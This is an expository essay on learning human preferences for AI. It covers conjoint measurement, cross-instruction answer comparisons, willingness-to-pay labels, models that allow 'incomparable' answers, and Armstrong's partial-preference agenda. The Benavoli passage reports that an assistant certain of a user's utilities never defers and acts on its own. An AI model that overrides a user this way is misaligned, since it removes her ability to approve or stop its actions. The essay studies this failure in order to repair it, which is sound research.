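Suppose a second television buyer, unlike the first, can identify exact ties. She is indifferent between a $400 television with a picture score of 8 and a $300 one with a score of 6. She is also indifferent between a $400 television with a score of 10 and a $300 one with a score of 8. The improvements from 6 to 8 and from 8 to 10 each make up for the same rise in price, so they must be equally valuable to her. We can therefore compare distances in value without asking her for any numbers or assuming that each dollar matters equally.

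More ties of this kind can extend the scale in equal steps. For the method to work, her ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also satisfy independence, so that if she prefers a score of 8 to a score of 6 at one price, she does so at every price. A further condition, double cancellation, concerns three prices a, b and c and three picture scores x, y and z:

If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x).

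This condition must hold if the value of a television is the sum of a number for its price and a number for its picture, because b and y appear on both sides when we add the first two comparisons, and so cancel. Two more technical conditions ensure that a large enough change in one attribute can make up for a change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. If all these conditions hold, we can find numbers for price and picture quality whose sum reproduces her ranking. We can choose only their zero points and a common unit, as we can when choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

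The usual health regression also adds up separate deductions, and people's judgments may not fit such a sum. Being unable to walk might matter less to someone whose pain already keeps her in bed. An older British value set, for a three-level version of the questionnaire, made an extra deduction if any attribute was at its worst level, which a simple sum cannot reproduce.

The original television buyer cannot provide the ties that the method needs, because she knows only roughly what a point of picture quality is worth to her. Many different scales fit her answers, and no single one represents her partial order. Conjoint measurement can therefore derive a single scale from comparisons alone, but only for someone whose ranking is already complete.

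### Comparing answers to different instructions

Developers of language models normally ask people to compare two answers to the same instruction. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, tested whether the instruction needs to be the same. They asked annotators to compare answers to two different instructions and choose the one that better answered its own instruction. Annotators could also choose "equal" if they had no clear preference, so "equal" included both ties and pairs they could not rank.

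The comparisons covered summaries of Reddit posts and answers to open-ended questions. Human annotators made 2,000 comparisons, and ChatGPT made about 50,000. ChatGPT judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the answer changed.

First, people and ChatGPT compared pairs of answers to different instructions. In each pair, both answers had won, or both had lost, against another answer to the same instruction. Together, people and ChatGPT preferred one of the two in 71 per cent of these pairs and called 29 per cent equal. In one pair, a user had asked why a dog without fleas was scratching, and the answer suggested that the cause was dry skin and recommended a bath. Another user had asked for chilli recipes, and the answer claimed to have no experience of cooking. Both had lost to better answers, but an annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it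 at least addressed the question.

When an answer that had won its earlier comparison was paired with one that had lost, the earlier loser won in 19 per cent of pairs and tied in 28 per cent. Preferring the earlier loser need not be inconsistent, because a television that loses to an excellent one may still be better than a television that beats a terrible one.

Two human annotators agreed slightly less often when the instructions differed.

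| Material | Same instruction | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Open-ended questions | 70.1 per cent | 68.8 per cent |

Bansal and colleagues report an average of 68 per cent for different instructions, but the two figures in the table average about 65. Either way, people can make many of these comparisons without a shared instruction, although they agree only moderately even with one.

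A language model trained on both kinds of comparison beat reference summaries 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.7 per cent for one trained only on same-instruction comparisons. Most of the advantage remained when the researchers gave both models the same amount of data. However, ChatGPT both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so the model may partly have learned ChatGPT's preferences.

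The annotators did share a covering consideration, how well each answer fulfilled its instruction. But knowing which answer did this better doesn't tell us which we would rather have, as in Johnson's example of Budweiser and Coke. A perfect chilli recipe may be a better answer than incomplete advice about chest pain, but the advice could matter far more. Bansal and colleagues expect the comparison to be harder when the instructions are very different, such as how to cook fried rice and how to steal a neighbour's wifi. They suggest pairing similar instructions.

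### Trade-offs between prompts

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider what a developer can learn from comparing answers to one prompt at a time. These comparisons are ordinal, meaning they show which answer is better but not by how much. The developer wants to choose between whole language models, and one model may answer some prompts better and others worse.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. A training method that sees only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. Therefore, no such method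 can guarantee every developer the model they prefer, however many comparisons of this kind it receives.

Each prompt is like an attribute of a television. Neither model dominates the other, and we can't learn from comparing them on each prompt separately how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. With thousands of prompts, one model will rarely dominate another.

The proof assumes that a developer's preferences over models are complete. If a developer has no settled view about how much medical advice matters compared with poetry, there may be no most preferred model, and leaving the two unranked would accurately reflect the developer's preferences.

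The proof also does not rule out every use of ordinal data. Asking each developer which of the two models they preferred would give an ordinal answer that settled the case immediately. Conjoint measurement shows that enough comparisons of whole packages can yield a scale. Whitfill and Slocum object that, in practice, someone might need weeks to decide between two real language models. Comparisons like those of Bansal and colleagues are quicker, but they rank answers by quality and do not show how much each prompt matters.

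### Willingness to pay for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for cardinal data, which show how much better one answer is than another. Labelers state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Training then looks for scores r whose differences match the stated amounts w as closely as possible, by making the total of

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

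as small as it can. If a labeler would pay $100 to correct a dangerous medical error and 20 cents for each of two improvements in style, a model that fixes the error is better even if it loses on the other two prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula can miss this difference, because almost everyone would choose the better answer in all three cases.

With complete data, this method provably selects the most preferred model if a dollar is worth the same to the person at every level of spending. Five labelers provided more than 25,000 judgments for the dataset and reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6 to 10 per cent longer.

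The labelers said what they would pay but never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues, which found that people typically overstate what they would pay by about a third, though some studies found much larger gaps. Overstating everything by the same proportion would not change the ranking of models, because it multiplies all the scores by a constant, but it would matter if people exaggerated more for medical advice than for poems.

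Instead of using money, some labelers gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and rated others relative to it. The dataset includes both kinds of judgment. The researchers also divided each labeler's figures by a measure of how widely those figures varied. This prevents rich labelers from having more influence, but it also removes any real difference in how much labelers care about better answers overall.

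A more basic problem is that the proof concerns the developer's preferences, while the data record what the labelers would pay. A healthy labeler might pay very little for correct advice about a disease she doesn't have. Only one labeler judged each training pair, and labelers agreed about 67 per cent of the time in a separate check, so the figures may depend heavily on which labeler answered.

Even so, the amounts seem to contain useful information. In one experiment, labelers ranked two simplified models that differed on three prompts, so the researchers knew which model each labeler preferred. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinal training. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model 92 per cent of the time, and ordinal training did so 33 per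 cent of the time.

The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained a full language model on the real data. On new pairs, both methods favoured the preferred answer about 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs for which labelers would pay more, the cardinal method scored 56.7 per cent and the ordinal method 52.8. On mainly stylistic differences, the ordinal method did better, scoring 66.7 per cent to the cardinal method's 55.6. We would expect this if the cardinal method gives up some style to get more important things right, but the researchers report no margins of error for these figures.

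### Pairs left unranked

The gaps in these datasets have different causes.

| Data | Pairs without a ranking |
|---|---|
| ETHICS scenarios | pairs that a majority did not confirm, and pairs nobody wrote |
| Videos | pairs with two or more dissenters, and pairs nobody showed |
| EQ-5D-5L levels | the 85 per cent of pairs in which attributes conflict |
| EQ-5D-5L value set | none |
| Same-instruction comparisons | answers to different instructions |
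| Scores fitted to willingness to pay | none |

Pairs that people disagree about are more likely to be missing from the common-sense datasets, even if each person has a firm preference. For example, half the workers might love a video of a spider while the rest hate it. Discarding such a pair, as Christiano and colleagues did in their 2017 experiments, leaves no record of the gap in the training data. Researchers could avoid this by recording how many people chose each option and how many skipped.

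Measurements make it easier to identify which pairs are unranked. Anyone who knows the levels of two health states can check whether each is better than the other on some attribute, even if nobody has been asked to compare them. But this test leaves unranked many pairs that people would find easy to rank. Almost anyone would choose slight difficulty walking over extreme pain, although neither state dominates the other. Exchange rates between attributes can rank such pairs, but a single set of average rates also ranks pairs on which people disagree.

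Keeping several sets of rates can preserve some of the gaps. Suppose we rank one health state above another only if both the English and the Japanese values do. Slight difficulty walking then ranks above extreme pain, because its value is higher in both England (0.942 to 0.665) and Japan (0.875 to 0.748). Extreme pain and being unable to walk remain unranked against each other because the two countries order them differently. Researchers could do the same with individual respondents' answers, and record a range for anyone who cannot name an exact number of years.

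## Learning methods that allow incomparable options

Using several sets of trade-off rates can leave some health states unranked, but this works because a questionnaire already lists the attributes. A learner that compares videos, essays or a robot's movements usually has no such list, so it has to infer from people's answers both what they care about and which options they cannot rank.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

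Benavoli and colleagues argue that even a fully rational person will look error-prone to a learner if she must always pick one option. Suppose the television buyer has two utilities, one for enjoyment and one for thrift. Television A leads C by 2 points on enjoyment and trails it by 1.8 on thrift, so she cannot rank them. If a researcher makes her choose, she averages the two utilities, giving enjoyment a weight w between 0 and 1. She picks A if

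2w − 1.8(1 − w) > 0,

which is true when w is above about 0.47. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she aims for the same weight each time but doesn't apply it consistently. If her weight averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks A about 60 per cent of the time and C about 40 per cent.

If A led by 2 points on enjoyment and 1.8 on thrift, every weight would favour A, and she would always pick it. In general, if x leads y by d₁ on the first utility and d₂ on the second, and her weight has mean t and standard deviation τ, then approximately

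P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The denominator plays the role of random error, and it is largest when the utilities conflict. A learner that assumes a single utility will conclude that A is slightly better and that the buyer is careless.

How certain an AI assistant is about its user's utilities affects whether it lets her overrule it. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the assistant has found an alternative to the user's current plan. It can carry out the alternative, do nothing, or defer to her and let her approve or stop it. Suppose the assistant thinks the alternative is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than her plan. Acting alone then gains nothing on average, while deferring gains 1 point if she always chooses correctly and 0.8 if she errs one time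 in ten. But if the assistant is certain that the alternative is 2 points better, acting alone gains 2 points, and deferring gains only 1.8 with the same error rate. An assistant that is certain of her utilities and thinks she makes mistakes therefore never defers.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only the best-fitting utility function, it never deferred. Each simulated person had one utility function, so these runs tested the effect of errors but not of incomparability.

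The proposed repair is to let the buyer say that two options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person with several utilities is then never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing. This guarantee is limited, because the assistant still needs a way to pick when several actions are undominated. An assistant that is uncertain about the buyer's utilities may also defer to her when she is forced to choose, even if it thinks she sometimes errs. Keeping track of uncertainty therefore removes part of the danger, but it doesn't identify which options she cannot rank.

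People can also struggle to choose because two options are almost equally good on a single utility. Benavoli and colleagues treat this separately, as a limit on what a person can discern. A larger difference between the options would remove this difficulty, but if each option is better on a different utility, they can remain incomparable even when both differences grow.

They also demonstrate a learner that accepts both options as an answer. A simulated person with two hidden utilities rejected an option if another beat it on both utilities, and otherwise kept both options. From 100 choices among 60 options, the learner recovered the general shape of the two utilities. The simulated person kept both options in a pair that scored (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88), although the second trails by only 0.37 on one utility and leads by 5.83 on the other. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so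 even a tiny disadvantage on one utility prevents a preference.

### Four answers and several utilities

In the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model of Drago and colleagues, each option has d utilities, one for each objective. The differences between x's utilities and y's are δ₁ to δ_d, and their sizes matter. A person who compares x and y can say that x is better, that x is worse, that she is indifferent, or that the two are incomparable, and each answer has a score.

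| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| x is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| x is worse | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2 |
| indifferent | α |
| incomparable | γD + β |

D measures how unevenly the differences are spread. If m is their average, then

D = √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δ_d − m)²).

The numbers α and β represent the person's general readiness to answer "indifferent" or "incomparable". The conflict parameter γ controls how much an uneven spread adds to the score for "incomparable". The probability of an answer is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all four answers. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

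With two objectives, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, if x leads by 3 on both objectives, the scores in the table's order are 3, −3, 0.5 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 20.09, 0.05, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 22.78. The probability of "better" is 20.09/22.78, or about 88 per cent.

If x leads by 3 on one objective and trails by 3 on the other, the differences add up to zero, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. D is √(9 + 9), or about 4.24. The four powers are now 1, 1, 1.65 and 69.6, which gives "incomparable" a probability of about 95 per cent.

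The same settings give a strange result for an easier comparison.

| Differences | Better | Worse | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| (3, 0) | 30% | 2% | 11% | 57% |

In the last row, as with televisions A and B, one option dominates the other, yet the model predicts that the buyer will most often call them incomparable. D measures how unequal the differences are, so it can be large even if none of them favours y. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this problem. With two objectives, keeping γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71) solves it. At γ = 0.5, the model assigns differences of (3, 0) a 48 per cent probability of "better" and 31 per cent of "incomparable", while (3, −3) still has a 70 per cent probability of "incomparable".

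### The range of the conflict parameter

Drago and colleagues set basic requirements for any model of these four answers. If two options are equal on every objective, "indifferent" should be the likeliest answer. If the differences are equally large on every objective and grow without limit, the likeliest answer should be "better" when all of them favour x, "worse" when all favour y, and "incomparable" when some favour each. Their model meets these requirements if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and

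γ > (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)).

They would also like "better" to be likelier than "incomparable" whenever x dominates y. Their model guarantees this if, in addition,

γ < √d / (2√(d − 1)).

| Objectives | γ must be above | γ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets both conditions. If x is better by one point on three objectives and worse by one point on the fourth, "better" scores 1 and D is about 1.73, so "incomparable" scores higher only if γ is above 0.58. But if x is better by one point on one objective and equal on the other three, "better" scores 0.5 and D is about 0.87, so "better" scores higher only if γ is below 0.58.

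When γ is below its upper limit, one option can be preferred to another without dominating it. With two objectives, γ = 0.5 and β = 0, "better" is more likely than "incomparable" whenever x's gain on one objective is more than about 5.8 times its loss on the other. At γ = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times. The model can therefore represent a buyer who knows her rate of exchange between the objectives only roughly, and a smaller γ means she knows it more precisely.

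### Why fitting the model is difficult

Fitting the model means adjusting the utilities to reduce a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the person's actual answer. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the difference between two scores. When the scores are a linear function of known features, any local minimum of the loss is therefore its lowest value. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements can have a convex loss for all four answers.

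To see why, consider pairs with differences of (z, −z), where z runs from a large negative number to a large positive one. At both ends, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability stays above one quarter and its loss stays bounded. A convex curve that stays bounded in both directions must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, for every z. At z = 0, "indifferent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than one half.

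The probability of "indifferent" must also fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would mean that it was never higher on the way there. But it must be above p at z = 0 and below p at that end, which is a contradiction.

At the ends, "better" and "worse" share the remaining probability, 1 − p, which is more than one half. Neither may exceed p, so neither can fall to zero. Their losses also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too. The probabilities of "better", "worse" and "incomparable" therefore add up to one everywhere, so "indifferent" has zero probability at z = 0, where it should be the most likely answer.

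In practice, a search may stop at a solution that is better than those around it but not the best overall. In Drago and colleagues' model, only the "incomparable" answers cause this problem. They can find the best solution for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they have no efficient procedure for three.

### Guarantees and what the answers leave open

If the search finds the best solution, the model's predicted probabilities approach the person's true ones as the data grow. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the upper bound on the error. If the search stops at another solution, the bound includes an extra term proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data do not remove it. The guarantee is then weakest for people with many conflicts, for whom the model should be most useful. These results assume that the utilities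 are linear functions of features the engineer already knows.

Predicting answers is also easier than finding the utilities behind them. Halving γ and doubling each difference's distance from the average leaves every probability unchanged. Differences of (3, 0) with γ = 1 therefore give the same predictions as (4.5, −1.5) with γ = 0.5. Option x dominates y in the first case, but the objectives conflict in the second. The engineer can't distinguish these cases with any number of answers, so they have to choose a value for γ.

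Once the engineer has done so, the answers determine two utilities, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more objectives, infinitely many mixtures of them fit the answers equally well. Drago and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, any behaviour that is best under some weighting of the learned utilities is also best under some weighting of the true ones. For three, some of the learned behaviours may be only approximately undominated. Drago and colleagues consider the guarantees mostly empty for more than three.

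The logarithm of the ratio of "better" to "worse" answers equals the sum of the utility differences, so the answers always determine the sum of the utilities. This is a weakness if the buyer has no exchange rate between the objectives. Suppose she calls a pair incomparable 95 per cent of the time and occasionally says "better" or "worse" by accident. The model still calculates an overall ranking from those few answers, and the ranking may reflect only her slips.

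Drago and colleagues also assume that the engineer knows how many objectives there are and tells people about them when asking for comparisons. That seems reasonable for a self-driving car that must balance speed against safety, but less so for a choice between a television and a holiday, where an engineer who listed price and enjoyment might leave out rest. Drago and colleagues suggest trying several numbers of objectives and keeping the one that best predicts answers not used in training.

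They have not tested the model on people. They illustrate it with a simulated expert on a five-by-five grid, where the objectives are to reach a target in the bottom-right corner and to reach the top row. These objectives conflict because no step can be spent in both places. The model recovered both objectives well from 5,000 comparisons. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two learned objectives. The simulated expert answered according to the model's own formula, so the test could not show whether real people answer that way.

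### One reward from a partial ranking

A learner can also accept partial rankings without trying to learn where the gaps are. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) fit a single reward function to partial rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, combines people's comparisons with demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. It ranks good demonstrations above the AI system's current behaviour and bad ones below it.

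For each option, the method calculates the probability of choosing it from a set that contains the option and everything ranked below it. The buyer prefers A and C to B, so if r is the reward, her ranking has a probability of

[exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))] × [exp(r(C)) / (exp(r(C)) + exp(r(B)))].

B has nothing below it, so it contributes a factor of one. No factor compares A with C, and none includes the holiday. Training raises the rewards of A and C above B's. The rewards will still order A and C, but the buyer's answers don't determine which comes first.

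LEOPARD therefore treats a missing comparison only as missing data. This is sensible if nobody has asked the buyer to compare A and C, since a single reward can predict the answer from other comparisons. But if the buyer has considered both and cannot rank them, treating the comparison as missing is wrong, because the method cannot use that answer.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. Given comparisons and good demonstrations, it did better than two existing methods in all four. The researchers generated the feedback by computer from a known reward function that ranked every option. Comparisons were missing from the data only because they had not been requested, so the tests do not show how the method would handle options that really are incomparable.

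### Strict priorities

In 2022, Alihan Hüyük, William Zame and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed learning several rewards in lexicographic order. A lower-priority reward matters only when a person is indifferent on every higher one, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

A lexicographic ordering can describe someone who will not trade safety for any amount of money, which a single weighted sum of attributes may not do well. But a strict lexicographic ordering is complete, so it leaves no two options incomparable. If the buyer put picture quality first and price second, she would rank A above C and C above B. The method therefore replaces an exchange rate between values with an order of priority, and the buyer may have neither. It suits a person whose values have a clear order of importance better than one who cannot say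 which of two values should take priority.

### Asking about one value at a time

A developer can ask about each objective separately instead of inferring the objectives from overall comparisons. Drago and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Josef Dai and others that collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and LEMUR, a 2026 method by Manith Adikari and others that takes feedback from a different teacher for each objective.

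The buyer could say that A has the better picture and C the better price without deciding which television she prefers. A learner could then rank both A and C above B by dominance and leave them unranked relative to each other. Each answer would also be tied to a known objective, so the learner would avoid the mixing that affects the four-answer model when there are three or more objectives.

These questions take more of people's time, and they work only if the developer has chosen the right values. They also leave out the trade-offs people can make, such as MacIver's between accessibility and quality, so the developer would need to ask for some overall comparisons as well.

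Other methods use separate weights to settle the conflict. Drago and colleagues describe one from 2025 in which a person sees two behaviours and numerical weights for the objectives, then says which behaviour is better under those weights. This removes much of the ambiguity about the utilities, but they doubt that people can apply numerical weights reliably. The answer also doesn't show whether the person would choose those weights, because they are given in the question.

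### Chang's proposal for AI

Ruth Chang has applied her work on parity to AI, including in a 2025 draft on hard choices. She argues that designers should not assume that, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. She thinks a system should instead recognise hard choices and involve a person, who can commit to one of the options.

Letting people answer "incomparable" would help a system find such choices. This answer would not distinguish parity from incomparability in Chang's narrower sense, but that may not matter much if the system would leave the choice to the buyer in either case.

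Chang's proposal also affects what a system should learn from a choice. If the buyer commits to the holiday, her choice does not prove that she preferred it all along. A learner that records it as an ordinary comparison will rank options that she may want to leave unranked for next year. It could instead record the commitment together with its circumstances. But a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour cannot consult someone about every conflict, so Chang's proposal best fits infrequent, important choices.

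### Telling laziness from conflict

Some annotators will probably press an "incomparable" button to avoid thinking, especially if they are paid for each answer. But without the button, a lazy annotator can click at random. If a fifth of answers are random, an option that careful annotators choose 90 per cent of the time will win only 82 per cent of comparisons, and the data will not show which answers to ignore.

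Experiments with people are mildly encouraging. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants rarely said "I don't know" and took longest to answer when they did. Drago and colleagues cite Miguel Costa-Gomes and others (2022), who found that people allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose. They also cite Ravi Dhar's 1997 finding that people defer more often when options are similarly attractive. A single "can't decide" button would therefore record ties and conflicts as the same answer, which is a good reason to offer "indifferent" separately.

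The four-answer model suggests a way to detect lazy annotators. Suppose two annotators, both with α = 0.5, call a pair with differences of (3, −3) incomparable 95 per cent of the time. One responds to conflict (γ = 1, β = 0), while the other mostly ignores the options (γ close to zero, β = 4.24). They answer "incomparable" at very different rates when the differences change.

| Differences | Responds to conflict | Mostly ignores the options |
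|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 95% | 95% |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 70% | 95% |
| (3, 3) | 4% | 76% |

Developers could include some pairs in which one option clearly dominates the other, and check how often each annotator calls them incomparable. They could also vary how much the objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues need such variation for their results, because it separates an annotator's general readiness to say "incomparable" from the effect of conflicting objectives. Their guarantees assume that β is not positive, so they do not fully cover the second annotator. The same bound still holds if a term is added for how badly the model fits.

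These checks would miss someone who answers easy questions carefully but gives up on every hard one. A developer could ask a random sample of annotators which option is better on each value. If the buyer says that A has the better picture and C the lower price, the conflict is real, but she may still have avoided weighing it. Offering her a bonus to think again, whatever answer she gives, could help show whether she can't rank the options or didn't try. If she then settles on A and gives the same answer a week later, her first answer probably reflected a lack of effort.

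## Extending a learned ordering to new cases

A developer can ask the television buyer to reconsider two options she has seen, but a learner mostly has to rank options she hasn't seen. To do this, it must assume something about how her preferences extend to them. The assumption is modest when the new option is another television. It is larger when an attribute lies outside the range she has considered, and larger still when the option is of another kind, such as a holiday.

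### Televisions, temperatures and holidays

Suppose the shop adds television F, which costs $350 and has a picture score of 8. F has the same picture score as A at a lower price, so it ranks above A by dominance, and therefore above B. It costs $50 more than C and scores two points higher. If the buyer values a point at between $40 and $60, those two points are worth at least $80 to her, so F is also better than C. A learner can work this out without asking her, provided the listed attributes still include everything she cares about. If F's maker had sold her two sets that broke, she might rank F last for a reason missing from the learner's description.

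Suppose someone compares rooms heated to between 12 and 20 degrees Celsius and always prefers the warmer one. A learner could conclude that warmer is better, or that closer to 21 degrees is better. Both rules predict every comparison she has made, and more comparisons in the same range cannot distinguish them. But the first rule ranks a 40-degree room above all the others, while the second ranks it below the 12-degree room. To rank rooms outside the observed range, the learner has to assume that the pattern inside it continues. Asking her to compare 20 degrees with 30 would test this assumption.

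The learner has no pattern to follow when ranking televisions against holidays. Szpilrajn's argument shows that it can rank an incomparable pair either way without contradicting anything she has said. More comparisons among televisions or among holidays don't help. The learner needs an assumption that connects the two kinds, such as a shared purpose or a rate of exchange.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

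Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to build a complete utility function from a person's many small, incomplete and sometimes conflicting preferences. He began in 2019 with *Partial preferences and models*, which divides the description of a world into foreground variables, the few things a person is thinking about, and background variables, everything else. A partial preference picks two foreground values, y₊ and y₋, and holds that

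(y₊, z) is better than (y₋, z) for every background z.

In his example, a person is deciding whether to run or walk home. The foreground might include how tired she is and whether she will be late to meet a friend. The background includes Sweden's GDP and the number of deaths from malaria, which she can ignore.

She can ignore them only within what Armstrong calls a reasonable range. If malaria were killing a large share of the population, or if gamblers had bet billions on whether she would run, her choice might change. A partial preference is therefore more like "other things normal" than "other things equal", and a learner can leave the reasonable range without changing anything in the foreground. Armstrong accepts that people's ideas of this range are implicit, incomplete and often wrong.

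He soon found the definition too narrow to express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". It compares only two worlds for any given background, so it cannot rank three smiling people above two and two above one. A separate preference for each pair of neighbouring numbers would cover these cases, but a single thought would then be represented as a long list of preferences.

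His second version used a preorder, which can rank worlds that have the same background but different numbers of smiling people. The worlds then split into chains, one for each background, and worlds in different chains cannot be compared.

### From chains to numbers

To get a utility function, Armstrong spaced the worlds in each chain two points apart and centred the chain on zero. In a chain of n + 1 worlds, the world k places from the bottom scores 2k − n. A world that the preference doesn't rank scores zero.

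One way to extend the ordering is to score each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. This allows comparisons between different kinds of goods, but those comparisons depend on the scoring convention. Suppose a buyer has ranked five televisions and, separately, two holidays. The televisions score −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the holidays score −1 and 1. The best television outscores the best holiday only because she has ranked more televisions.

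For preorders that branch, Armstrong used least squares. The method minimizes the sum of the squared score gaps across direct comparisons, meaning those with no other option in between. It keeps the average gap at two points and the average score of each connected group at zero. The original buyer prefers A to B and C to B, so both gaps are 2, which gives A and C scores of 2/3 and B a score of −4/3. The holiday is connected to no other option and scores 0. The method therefore ties A with C and places the holiday between them and B, which supplies all four of the comparisons she had not made.

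One reader asked why a preorder should split into chains, since a person can prefer one world to each of two others without ranking those two. The buyer's preferences branch too, because two televisions are ranked above a third but not against each other. Armstrong answered that preorders don't have to split into chains, but that sensible partial preferences do. Another reader accepted the mathematics for preferences about a single feature but objected to calling that case the sensible one.

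A third reader gives a more damaging example. A person might prefer more social connection when everyone has food, water and shelter. She might also prefer a country with a good safety net if she were living in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different worlds, so they form two chains, and the method gives both chains the same average. With two worlds in each chain, extreme poverty with a good safety net scores 1, while a world where everyone has food, water and shelter but little social connection scores −1. The person never expressed that ranking, and hardly anyone would endorse it.

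### The village, the Earth and the stars

*Toy model piece #4* replaces the preorder with a one-to-one map that turns each better world into a worse one. For "more people are better", the map removes one person and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Applying it repeatedly produces a chain that ends when nobody is left. Armstrong thought this came closer to what people have in mind, because the map identifies the change that makes one world better than another.

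We cannot divide every world into the same foreground and background. Armstrong imagines an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth, and a civilisation spread across the stars where many people are uploads (minds running on computers). We can make sense of adding or removing one person in each world. But the village stops being a village after perhaps a few thousand people, the Earth might hold trillions, and the third civilisation could hold far more. A single division into "number of people" and "everything else" would have to allow every number with every background, including an idyllic village of a trillion people. "One more person" therefore makes sense only within a range that depends on the background.

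A reader asked how the map could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since a one-to-one map cannot send apples to both. Armstrong would split this preference in two. The television buyer similarly needs two maps, because A and C are both better than B. One map could lower the picture score by two points, and the other could raise the price by $100. This seems natural, since she has a different reason for each preference.

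### Adding preferences together

Armstrong still had to combine a person's partial preferences. He initially planned to give each one its own normalised utility function and add up the functions. For a single preference between two options, the function assigns 1/2 to the better option, −1/2 to the worse one, and 0 to everything else.

Suppose a buyer prefers television A to B, and prefers B to each of two poor televisions, D and G. Each win adds 1/2 to a television's score, and each loss subtracts 1/2. A scores 1/2 from its one win. B loses 1/2 to A but gains 1/2 twice, so it also scores 1/2. A and B tie, although the buyer directly ranked A above B. If she also preferred B to a third poor television, B would overtake A. B's score rises because it appears in more comparisons, and the extra ones are against weak options.

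His repair treats each preference as a target for the distance between two options. If she prefers x to y with strength w, then U(x) − U(y) should be close to w, and the method minimises the total of

(U(x) − U(y) − w)²

over all her preferences. With every strength equal to 1, the three preferences fit perfectly.

| Television | Adding utilities | Matching distances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 |
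| B | 1/2 | 0 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| G | −1/2 | −1 |

Now suppose she adds that she prefers A to D, also with strength 1. Her other preferences already imply by transitivity that she prefers A to D, but they put A two points above D instead of one. The best compromise makes A 2/3 of a point better than B, and B 2/3 of a point better than D, which puts A 4/3 of a point above D. Armstrong thinks the distance should shrink, because a strength of 1 means that she doesn't prefer A to D very much.

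G stays one point below B, so as a side effect D now ranks above G, although she never compared the two. This inference is reasonable if her stated strengths are accurate, but if she said "1" for every preference because she had no better number, the ranking is an accident of which questions she answered.

The repair also does not help with options that no chain of comparisons connects. Armstrong still gives each unconnected group the same average. He tried his method on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot had no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere, so the method centred the belt's values on zero. The resulting values, which Armstrong called odd, gave a bonus for an egg at the start of the belt, although common sense suggests only penalties for letting it travel towards the exit.

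A new item can lack a definite place in the ordering even when it seems to be of a known kind. When a purple cube arrives in the same example, Armstrong lists three ways to extend the robot's preferences to it, including ignoring it. Which is best depends on how the learning algorithm extends concepts, on defaults the designers choose, or on the robot's preferences about its own preferences.

### Manfred's criticism

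One reader, Manfred, liked Armstrong's agenda more than most proposals for value learning but thought it specified too many parts by hand. He compared it with early image recognition, where researchers designed features and reasoning steps themselves, but much larger models with few hand-designed parts later did better. He also suspected that much of the difficulty was hidden in the agenda's first step. To extract a partial preference, a system has to work out which simplified picture of the world a person was using when she expressed it, and this may require a good general understanding of people.

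He was especially wary of using people's views about how to reason to settle conflicts between their preferences, because people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

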